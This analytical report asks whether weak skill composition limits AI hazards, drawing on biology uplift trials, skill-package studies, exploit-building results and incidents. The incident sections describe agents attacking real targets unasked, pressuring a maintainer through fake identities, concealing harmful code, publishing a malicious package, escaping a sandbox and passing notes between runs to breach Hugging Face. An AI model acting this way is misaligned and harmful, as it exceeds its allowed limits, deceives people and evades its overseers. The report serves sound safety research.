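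To show that the errors come from failing to combine skills, Anthropic would have to ask the model about each critical point separately and get correct answers. Its other tests are similar but don't settle the question. Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22, and 0.81 and 0.94 on two longer virology tasks. Those scores give credit for partial success, but a single critical error makes a real procedure fail completely.

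In the other trial, ten biologists each used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts graded the plans. The experts judged that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. In several cases, the participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without objecting. This failure to judge the whole plan resembles the failure to see how steps fit together, which limited models in the mathematics and network tests. Physical difficulty can't explain it, because the trial involved only planning.

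### Results from newer models

Anthropic did not include the protocol trial among the tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 or of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, so there is no later figure to set beside the 4.3 errors. Some of its automated tests do allow a comparison:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| First long virology task | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
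| Second long virology task | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

These scores stayed almost the same. Anthropic changed the software for the image questions before testing Mythos 5.1. It attributes Mythos 5's lower scores on the long tasks to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic redesigned the scenario trial. Each of the five teams had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, but every plan still had critical gaps. In separate tests, experts reported that Mythos 5 underestimated how failures accumulate in laboratory work, and Anthropic found the same weakness in Mythos 5.1. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no more helpful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that several of these weaknesses remained.

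The November results for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from different exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 27 of 32 responses, participants said the work would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the success rate on a single computational task, protein design, rose from 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1 to 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

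OpenAI's published ratings are too coarse to show whether models' plans are getting closer to complete. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6's biological capability as High, one level below Critical, and OpenAI gave its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the same rating. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announces a Critical rating for cybersecurity but no such change for biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* separates tests of knowledge from tests of multi-step work. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of the four knowledge tests.

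Skill at designing proteins rose while feasibility stayed low, as the limit view predicts. But the results cover only seven months, the exercises kept changing, and the most important ratings came from small groups of experts. In cybersecurity, about a year passed between the first success on expert puzzles and the first complete attack on a cyber range. A similar delay in biology would produce results much like these.

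### Separating the two barriers

The trials so far suggest that planning and physical work are both barriers. Written plans contain critical errors, and Anthropic cautions that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between plan and execution. A project must clear both barriers, so their success rates multiply. Suppose a model's plan is sound 10 percent of the time and a novice can carry out a sound plan 5 percent of the time. The project then succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. If the model always wrote sound plans, the success rate would rise to 5 percent, and the remaining protection would come entirely from the difficulty of the physical work.

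An experiment could separate the barriers by using a harmless procedure and varying who writes the plan and who carries it out. No published trial has done this.

| Plan | Novices carry it out | Experienced technicians carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| From a model | Failure fits either explanation | Failure points to the plan |
| From an expert | Failure points to the physical work | Success shows that the procedure is workable |

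The technicians would have to follow the plan literally, because a skilled person might correct its mistakes without mentioning them. The procedure would have to run from beginning to end, with each stage using the product of the one before. Asking the model about each critical point separately would then show which faults in the plan came from missing knowledge and which came from weakness at combining skills.

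How long the protection lasts depends on whether the main barrier is composition or physical skill. If it is composition, a better model could remove it quickly, as happened in the network tests. A lack of physical skill should remain a barrier for longer, though automation could replace some of that skill. SecureBio already tests whether models can write code for a laboratory robot.

### What expert users add

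A person who understands the whole project may be able to make up for the model's weakness at combining skills. Specialists guiding Mythos Preview consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios, unlike the ten biologists in the trial. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

In the protocol trial, Mythos Preview working alone made about as many critical errors as biologists working with it, so the biologists' general training seems to have added little. The relevant expertise may be more specialized than a PhD in biology provides.

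An exercise with Mythos 5 produced a different result. Six PhD-level biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models to design ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, that could happen by chance up to 20 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the non-specialists had an advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical conflicts that the model had missed. Every team had a model, so neither exercise measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without one. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

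Experts can also do much of this work unaided, so a feasible plan from an expert using a model does not show that the model made the plan possible. The model mostly makes such experts faster. The typical specialist who tested Mythos Preview rated its help at 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved useful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

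## Studies of software skill packages used together

The cyber and biology tests each cover a hazard that someone chose in advance, so they cannot show how many harmless abilities become dangerous when combined. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills, so nobody can form every pair. Skill packages are much easier to count, because public registries list them and anyone can download and inspect them.

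### What a package adds to an agent

A skill package is a folder that a user installs. The main file contains a name, a short description and instructions for a kind of task, and the folder may also include programs for the agent to run. At first the agent sees only the name and description. It opens the instructions only if it judges the package relevant, so an installed package may go unused.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes packages, which supply procedures, from a model's own capabilities, which training develops, and from tools, which provide the actions available to it. A package for sending email tells the model how to send messages and may include a program that does so, but it does not make the model more persuasive. Two packages can be dangerous together because of the access they provide, and that access is the same for a strong model as for a weak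 one.

The counting formula concerns a model's own skills, so the share of dangerous package pairs does not estimate the unknown share in that formula. Experiments in which agents use the packages are more relevant, because an agent must combine skills to pass one package's output correctly to another.

Lee and colleagues cite a registry that grew from 2,179 packages to 40,285 in 20 days, which raised the number of possible pairs from about 2.4 million to 811 million. Nobody can check that many pairs by hand, so most checks cover one package at a time.

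### Proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Spera proves that checking the parts separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send messages to anyone but cannot see the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if they share what they have.

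In the formal model behind the proof, taking capabilities away from a safe system never makes it unsafe, because none of the capabilities prevents harm in the way a filter would. Every unsafe system therefore contains at least one smallest unsafe set, which becomes safe if it loses any one capability. A complete list of these sets would make new systems easy to check, but the list could be enormous. Thirty capabilities can form about 155 million sets of 15, and because none of those sets contains another, they could in principle all be smallest unsafe sets.

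Spera acknowledges that computer security specialists have known about this kind of failure for decades. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The paper also reports that 42.6 percent of 900 records of agents using several tools contained a step that depended jointly on two or more others. That figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to work out the cost of a trip, not hazards.

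### Counting dangerous pairs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how common dangerous pairs of skill packages are. They downloaded 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a program to look for signs of eight kinds of access, such as reading files, sending data over the internet, using passwords and starting other programs. They also defined ten dangerous combinations of access, such as reading files and sending data, which together could let software leak private documents.

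The program found at least one dangerous combination within each of 869 packages. The researchers treated the other 651 as individually safe. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of the pairs (22.25 percent), the two packages together had a dangerous combination.

That figure is too high because the program was deliberately over-inclusive. It searched descriptions as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a package used credentials. To estimate how many matches were real, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 for each of the ten combinations. Two language models assessed each match, and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2 percent of the matches were real risks (95 percent confidence interval, 11.3 to 27.4 percent).

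Multiplying 22.25 percent by 18.2 percent, which gives 4.05 percent, does not reliably estimate the share of pairs that are dangerous. The first is a percentage of pairs and the second is a percentage of matches, and one pair can match several combinations. For example, two packages that can together use passwords, read files and send data match at least three of the ten combinations. The 47,075 flagged pairs have 78,878 matches in total.

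Suppose, for example, that ten flagged pairs have 20 matches, of which four, or 20 percent, are real. Applying that rate to the ten pairs gives an estimate of two dangerous pairs. The true number would be four if each real match belonged to a different pair, or one if all four belonged to the same pair.

If 18.2 percent of the registry's matches are real, that is about 14,400 matches. If each belonged to a different pair, 6.8 percent of all pairs would be dangerous. Because the 18.2 percent comes from a sample, this maximum could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 10.2 percent. The true share is lower if some pairs contain several real matches, and it could be below 4.05 percent. Estimating the share directly would require checking every match of each sampled pair.

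The 18.2 percent figure also depends heavily on a few judgments. File leaks make up 43 percent of all matches, and the reviewer considered two of the 20 sampled leaks real. Judging two more to be real would have raised the overall figure to about 22.5 percent. One person made all the final decisions after seeing the models' answers, and never overruled the models when they agreed with each other.

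Pairs may also add less danger than these figures suggest, because so many packages fail the check by themselves. Lee and colleagues report a median of four packages in a sample of moderately popular software projects that had more than one. Someone who installed four of the 1,520 packages at random would have about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that the program had flagged individually. Many of those flags are probably false, but where they are correct, the dangerous combination already exists inside one package.

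Stricter checks leave even fewer packages that count as safe. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 packages from the same registry, and more than 90 percent of the most popular ones failed. The number of harmless packages that become dangerous together therefore depends heavily on the standard used to judge a package harmless.

### Willingness to use a dangerous combination

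An agent that has a dangerous combination of access may never use it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would, using a "dropper", an attack that downloads a program and runs it. They gave three Claude models the text of real packages and access to a command line, then asked directly for the attack. Each model had nine attempts, three with each of three pairs of packages.

| Model | Tried to download and run | Tried to download only | Refused |
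|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The attack takes only two short commands, which any of these models can write, so the difference must come mainly from their willingness to carry it out. Six models from other developers received the same request but could only answer in text. Three complied all nine times, and the most cautious complied fully once.

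A model's caution can depend on the setting. Sonnet 4.6 always refused the dropper attack, but in trials that described the packages abstractly and covered three kinds of attack, it attempted a forbidden action 10 times out of 27, compared with 4 for Haiku 4.5 and 3 for Opus 4.

The researchers then kept the dropper request the same and changed only the packages. Across the six models from other developers, 17 of 18 answers complied with no packages installed, 11 with the dangerous pair, 12 with an unrelated pair, and 11 or 12 with a single package. The dangerous pair had no special effect, and the models' willingness to follow the request mattered more than which packages they had. The test included only three attempts per model in each condition and no Claude models.

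This result is less surprising given that the attack needed nothing from the packages. An agent with a command line can often already read files, use the internet and run programs. When it can, counting the access that two packages provide overstates what they add.

Packages have more influence when their instructions fit the request. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave harmless packages to five models on three sets of tasks. The packages raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent did something unsafe by the same amount.

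The researchers tested agents with packages suited to each request, packages chosen at random, and irrelevant text of the same length. Agents acted unsafely on 53.4 percent of harmful requests with suitable packages, 43.4 percent with random ones and 39.1 percent with irrelevant text, so longer instructions alone do not explain the effect.

In one example, an agent refused to put a phone in a microwave, but did so when a harmless package was installed, even though it recognised the danger. Here the package changed the agent's willingness to act. In other cases, the package's instructions may have improved the agent's ability, helping it get far enough to do something unsafe. The overall figures do not separate these two effects.

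An agent that combines skills too poorly to finish a harmful task can still cause some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 runs that were safe without packages but unsafe with them. In 24 of these, the agent did something unsafe on the way to the harmful goal but never achieved it.

### The chance of taking a harmful path

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, study paths, in which an agent carries the output of one package over to the next. They divide the risk of a path into two parts:

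path risk = chance that the agent takes the path × chance of harm if it does

If an agent takes a path half the time and causes harm on 60 percent of those occasions, the path risk is 30 percent. Better composition could raise either rate by making the agent more likely to see that two packages fit together or to use them successfully. A cautious agent could have a low path risk even if it were excellent at composition.

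Their first experiment used 150 pairs of packages. One package in each pair could find things, such as files or devices, and the other could act on them, for example by changing who had access. The researchers counted an attempt as harmful only if the second package changed the same item the first had found. They used simulated files and services.

No attempt caused harm with only the finding package, and 1.4 percent did with only the acting package. The average rose to 33.6 percent when the agent had both packages and an ordinary request that did not tell it to build a harmful chain. The low starting point was almost inevitable because the definition of harm required one package to find the item and the other to change it, so the differences between models are more informative than the increase.

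| Model | Harm after an ordinary request | Harm when told to use both packages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 33.6% | 35.9% |

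Telling the agents to use both packages made little difference for most models. If nearly every agent given that instruction took the path, then most agents that went on to cause harm could also find the path without help, and recognising how two packages fit together would be only a small obstacle.

The low rates at the bottom of the table probably do not result from weakness at combining skills. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, so it can connect two packages. Caution is a more likely explanation, but Xie and colleagues do not report the two parts of path risk separately, so their results cannot confirm it.

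### More packages, more paths

Weak composition could matter more in longer sequences of packages. Ten packages can form 90 ordered sequences of two and 720 of three. If every sequence had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be about 9 percent for the sequences of two and 51 percent for the sequences of three. Most sequences would make no sense in practice, and the calculation assumes that longer sequences are as risky as shorter ones. As in the counting formula, the total risk would fall with length only if the risk per sequence fell faster than the number of sequences grew. Going from two packages to three, the risk per sequence would have to fall to less than an eighth.

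Agents seem to have trouble with several packages at once. In *SkillsBench* (2026), packages raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 18.0 percentage points when a task came with one package, by 19.0 points with two or three, and by only 10.1 points with four or more. The tasks differed between these groups, so the number of packages may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. *SkillFusion* (2026) describes a spreadsheet test in which agents did worse with several packages simply joined together than with none. The packages' instructions can interfere with each other.

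An agent may also fail to open a package it needs. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 60 percent chance of opening each of four relevant packages opens all four only 13 percent of the time. That would prevent many long combinations, but a 40 percent loss per package is much too small to offset an eightfold increase in the number of paths. If most of the added paths are useless, a much smaller loss could offset the increase. No study has measured how path risk changes with length, and Xie and colleagues mainly tested one package followed by another.

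### Harm caused by poor composition

Weakness at combining things can cause harm as well as limit it, because an agent that combines information badly may do something dangerous that a more competent agent would not. Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments on such mistakes.

One experiment tested misplaced trust by giving five models the chance to install a harmful package in a simulated marketplace, 401 times each. Without an endorsement, the models installed it 1.1 percent of the time on average. After another package produced a favourable security review, the average rose to 83.9 percent. With that review, Claude Opus 4.6 installed the package in 25 percent of trials, and the other four models installed it in more than 96 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it every time, although it had never caused harm after an ordinary request in the experiment with finding and acting packages.

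The second is about mistaking advice for approval. For example, an advisory package might state that a request "appears documented", and the agent might treat this as permission. Ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. They approved 15.7 percent when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0 percent when it described a related task, and 34.0 percent when an advisory package had assessed the request favourably without authorising it.

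The related task description alone accounted for about 11 of the 18 points, so much of that increase did not come from combining packages. Approval rates also varied with the wording of the advice. In a subset of 52 requests, the models approved 14.6 percent with unrelated text, 18.4 percent when the advisory package gave only plain findings and 39.6 percent when it gave stronger advice. With related text and no advisory package, they approved 35.1 percent. Plain findings therefore had little effect, and the clearest danger comes from advice that resembles approval.

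Both mistakes can be failures of composition. In the notation g(f(x)), the first step, f, might establish that a request is low-risk, while the second, g, requires that a manager has approved it. An agent that composes the steps badly loses track of what the first result means, treats "low-risk" as "approved", and proceeds without noticing that the approval is missing. Each package works correctly, and the error occurs when the agent passes the result from one to the other.

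Trusting a security review is often sensible, so an agent that installs an unsafe package because it passed a review may be reasoning correctly from a false premise. To identify a failure of composition, the researchers would have to ask the model separately what the review established and what the installation required. If it answered both questions correctly but still installed the package, the error would lie in combining the answers. Mistaking advice for approval is a clearer case of this failure, because the advice never included the authorisation that the decision needed.

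Getting better at combining skills should therefore reduce some hazards and increase others. Suppose a task involves four handovers between packages and the agent is equally likely to handle each one correctly.

| Chance of handling each handover correctly | All four correct | At least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

As accuracy at each handover rises from 50 to 99 percent, a deliberate attack that needs all four handovers becomes about 15 times as likely to succeed, while tasks with a mistake become about 24 times rarer. Most mistakes are harmless, but if a fixed share of them does damage, accidents become rarer by the same factor.

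If models remained weak at combining skills, these accidents would continue, and a model too unreliable to carry out an attack could still install malicious software or approve a fraudulent payment. Proponents of the limit view, by contrast, usually treat persistent weakness as protection.

Newer model versions do not consistently make fewer of these mistakes. The rate of harmful installations after a favourable review fell from 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 25 percent for Opus 4.6, and the rate of risky approvals after strong advice fell from 53 percent for GLM-5 to 17 percent for GLM-5.1. But risky approvals rose from 7 percent for GPT-5.4 to 18 percent for GPT-5.5.

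Even a steady improvement might not reduce the number of accidents, because people give more work to agents that make fewer mistakes. If accuracy per handover rose from 90 to 99 percent and people then gave agents ten times as many four-handover tasks, the number of tasks with a mistake would increase by about 15 percent.

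## Hazards first noticed after training or release

The package experiments measured how often agents cause harm in situations researchers set up. Developers and evaluators have also found hazardous combinations of skills they were not looking for, some in a newly trained model and others only after agents had attacked someone.

A single incident proves that a model can complete a dangerous combination of skills, but even many incidents do not show how often attempts succeed, because few people report failures. Suppose one model completes a dangerous combination once in ten attempts and another once in a thousand. If people try the second model a hundred times as often, both produce the same number of incidents. Attempts that fail partway usually leave nothing to notice, so a collection of incidents makes models look better at combining skills than they are.

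Secrecy can bias the record the other way. In April 2026, more than 99 percent of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and could describe only the simplest exploits. Companies also choose when to publish. About two weeks after a July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under pressure to release more of its account.

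### Exploits that Anthropic did not train for

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something the software should prevent. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with the newer Mythos Preview on flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built one 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test left out the browser's outer defences, which an attack on a real user would also have had to get past.

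Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to build exploits, and attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. That fits Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which practice at combining string functions made a small model better at an unrelated number game. But Anthropic has not published the training data, and the model presumably practised programming a great deal, so outsiders can't tell how different building exploits was from the tasks it had practised.

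The jump from 2 to 181 successes could reflect a new ability to combine skills or improvement in a single skill. In the version of the test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, each model received 50 groups of crashes and had five attempts at each, or 250 in all. It had to pick a promising crash, turn it into limited control over the browser's memory, and build that into an exploit. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 percent of the time.

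Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 181 exploits mostly repeat very few combinations. When Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total, it could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

Oddly, a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when the two most useful flaws were missing. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that Sonnet had recognised these flaws as the best candidates but could not use them to gain control over memory, and so neglected others that it could have used. If they are right, Sonnet failed because it lacked the skill for this middle step, not because it combined skills badly. The older models may have lacked the same skill.

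Broad improvement could also produce such a jump, but it would have to be large. If an exploit took ten equally difficult steps, per-step accuracy would have to rise from about 61 percent to about 97 percent for the success rate to rise from two in 300 attempts to 72 percent.

Mythos Preview's work on the Linux operating system is better evidence of composition. A single Linux flaw often permits only one forbidden action, which achieves little if the other defences still work. In nearly a dozen cases, the model found two, three or four flaws and combined them to gain full control of a machine on which it already had an ordinary account. Carlini and colleagues say that the flaws and the ways of combining them were new, though the techniques were well known. In web browsers, the model combined the first flaws by itself, and staff then worked with it to extend the chain.

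The two models can be compared more directly on a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview found and exploited it with no help after the first request. If the guidance was mainly a plan, Opus 4.6 had the separate skills but could not combine them. If the person also solved a difficult step, the comparison is weaker evidence about the models' ability to combine skills. A cleaner test would give both models working versions of every part of the exploit and ask them only to join the parts, but Anthropic has not published one.

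Memory of published attacks explains little of this. Mythos Preview referred to existing walkthroughs in a few tests on old flaws, but Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes later tests on Firefox and Windows flaws that became public only after the models' training data ended. The model also produced working exploits for these flaws, in hours instead of the usual weeks.

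The model also failed at some combinations. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It could not build a working exploit from a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines separate, either. Each extra layer raises the number of flaws an attacker has to combine, so these failures may show the limit of how many the model can combine. Or the other flaws it needed may not exist, in which case better skill at combining flaws would not help.

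### An espionage campaign directed by people

People did more of the work of combining skills in a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

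The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions: from exploring a network to attacking it, from finding login details to using them, and from collecting data to taking it away. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

These figures measure effort, so they don't show who did the combining. The group mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download, and focused its own programming on connecting them. Its software kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and gathered the results. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the part of this system that divided attacks into tasks, and in another as carrying out tasks inside a larger system that managed the sequence. If the second description is right, the campaign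 resembles Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the Towers of Hanoi, in which a program combines the steps that the model supplies.

Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. This slowed the attackers down because they had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it hindered this group less because the people in charge needed only minutes to review hours of work.

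*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) shows that people can produce something harmful by combining the outputs of models that are each safe on their own.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, agents put together attacks on real targets without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated network challenges. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

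Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs were not independent trials. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, wrote the code, and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Programming, looking people up, writing persuasively and sustaining a long project are all benign skills, and nobody gave the agent a plan for combining them.

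People's caution stopped the agents from completing the chain. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

Errors in the test explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still took unsanctioned action. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour, which may have occurred before it was first noticed in July 2026.

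In its first report, AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was still in a fictional test. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to reach a security company's database.

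Throughout that run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but later withdrew that claim. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence alone, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model therefore judged the evidence better piece by piece than all together. This resembles a compositionality gap, except that here the gap caused harm instead of preventing it. Anthropic attributes it to biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the system was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A failure to combine the evidence is therefore probably not the whole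 explanation.

Unusually, Anthropic reported how many runs contained no such incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It missed a fourth, in a set of records from tests that Anthropic had wrongly believed were offline. A later search covered 481 million records, with a closer check of 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

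AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. The two counts use different definitions, and many of the runs that Anthropic searched may never have reached the internet or may have used weaker models. When Anthropic built a simulated puzzle that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. These rates depend so much on the situation that none of them can serve as an estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this severe.

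### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend. The system reached some internal datasets and several sets of login details, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not yet know which model was responsible for the break-in.

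Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during a test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it did not intend to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were trying to complete exercises in building exploits. They got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet, then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their task.

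Agents in separate runs each carried out part of the intrusion, leaving notes for one another in an internal software store that they could all reach. One agent found 14 exposed sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them there, and others reused what earlier agents had posted. Together, they ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of code. Many other attempts failed.

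Compounding errors provide much less protection when runs share progress. Suppose an attack has four stages and each run has a 10 percent chance of getting through any one of them. A run that starts from the beginning completes all four about once in 10,000 attempts. If each run instead starts from the furthest stage any earlier run reached, and attempts only the next one, the attack takes 40 runs on average. Sperisen and colleagues had seen one model use another's progress on a puzzle. In the intrusion, agents used each other's progress against a real target, and they passed on their results deliberately.

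Earlier signs of this behaviour appeared in May, when agents began leaving notes during training. The research model's training overlapped with that period, so it may have learned the habit then. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using the software store in this way, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found a new way to exchange notes the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

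Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models, connected the warning signs, and staff ended the intrusion by removing the intruder's access and rebuilding the affected machines. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

### How often composition was the barrier

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives a rough idea of how much of an attack's difficulty comes from combining its parts. The system scores the difficulty of each step, then adds as many as two points for planning and coordination, on a scale that usually ends at 10. In its worked example, an operation modelled on a Russian intelligence group, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole operation scores 5.4. Planning and coordination account for about 0.8 of the difference, and the accumulated difficulty of the other steps accounts for the remaining 1.2.

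On this scoring, most of the difficulty is in the steps, but Irregular measures difficulty for people. Models may find combining relatively harder, as they did in *AgentCoMa*, where non-experts had almost no compositionality gap. The real cases give a more direct, though less precise, indication:

| Case | Who or what combined the skills | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models and Firefox | The model | Probably a missing skill, possibly weak composition |
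| Mythos Preview and network attacks on Linux | The model | Layered defences |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People, their software and the model | False results that people had to check |
| Attempt on a public software project | One agent | A careful maintainer |
| Harmful Python package | One agent | Nothing before it reached a real database |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Many agents across separate runs | Detection by the target |

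The model's weakness at composition clearly held back one of the six, the espionage campaign, if passing false results from one step to the next counts as such a weakness. It may also have limited the first two. In the last three, all involving 2026 models, the published accounts give no sign that this weakness was what stopped the agents.

Selection partly explains that pattern, since the Python package and the intrusion became incidents only because the agents had already combined several steps. AISI's case is less affected by this bias because its staff reviewed all 122 runs and so could also have found attempts that failed early. They still credit human vigilance with stopping the worst attempts. But most of what they found came from a single agent.
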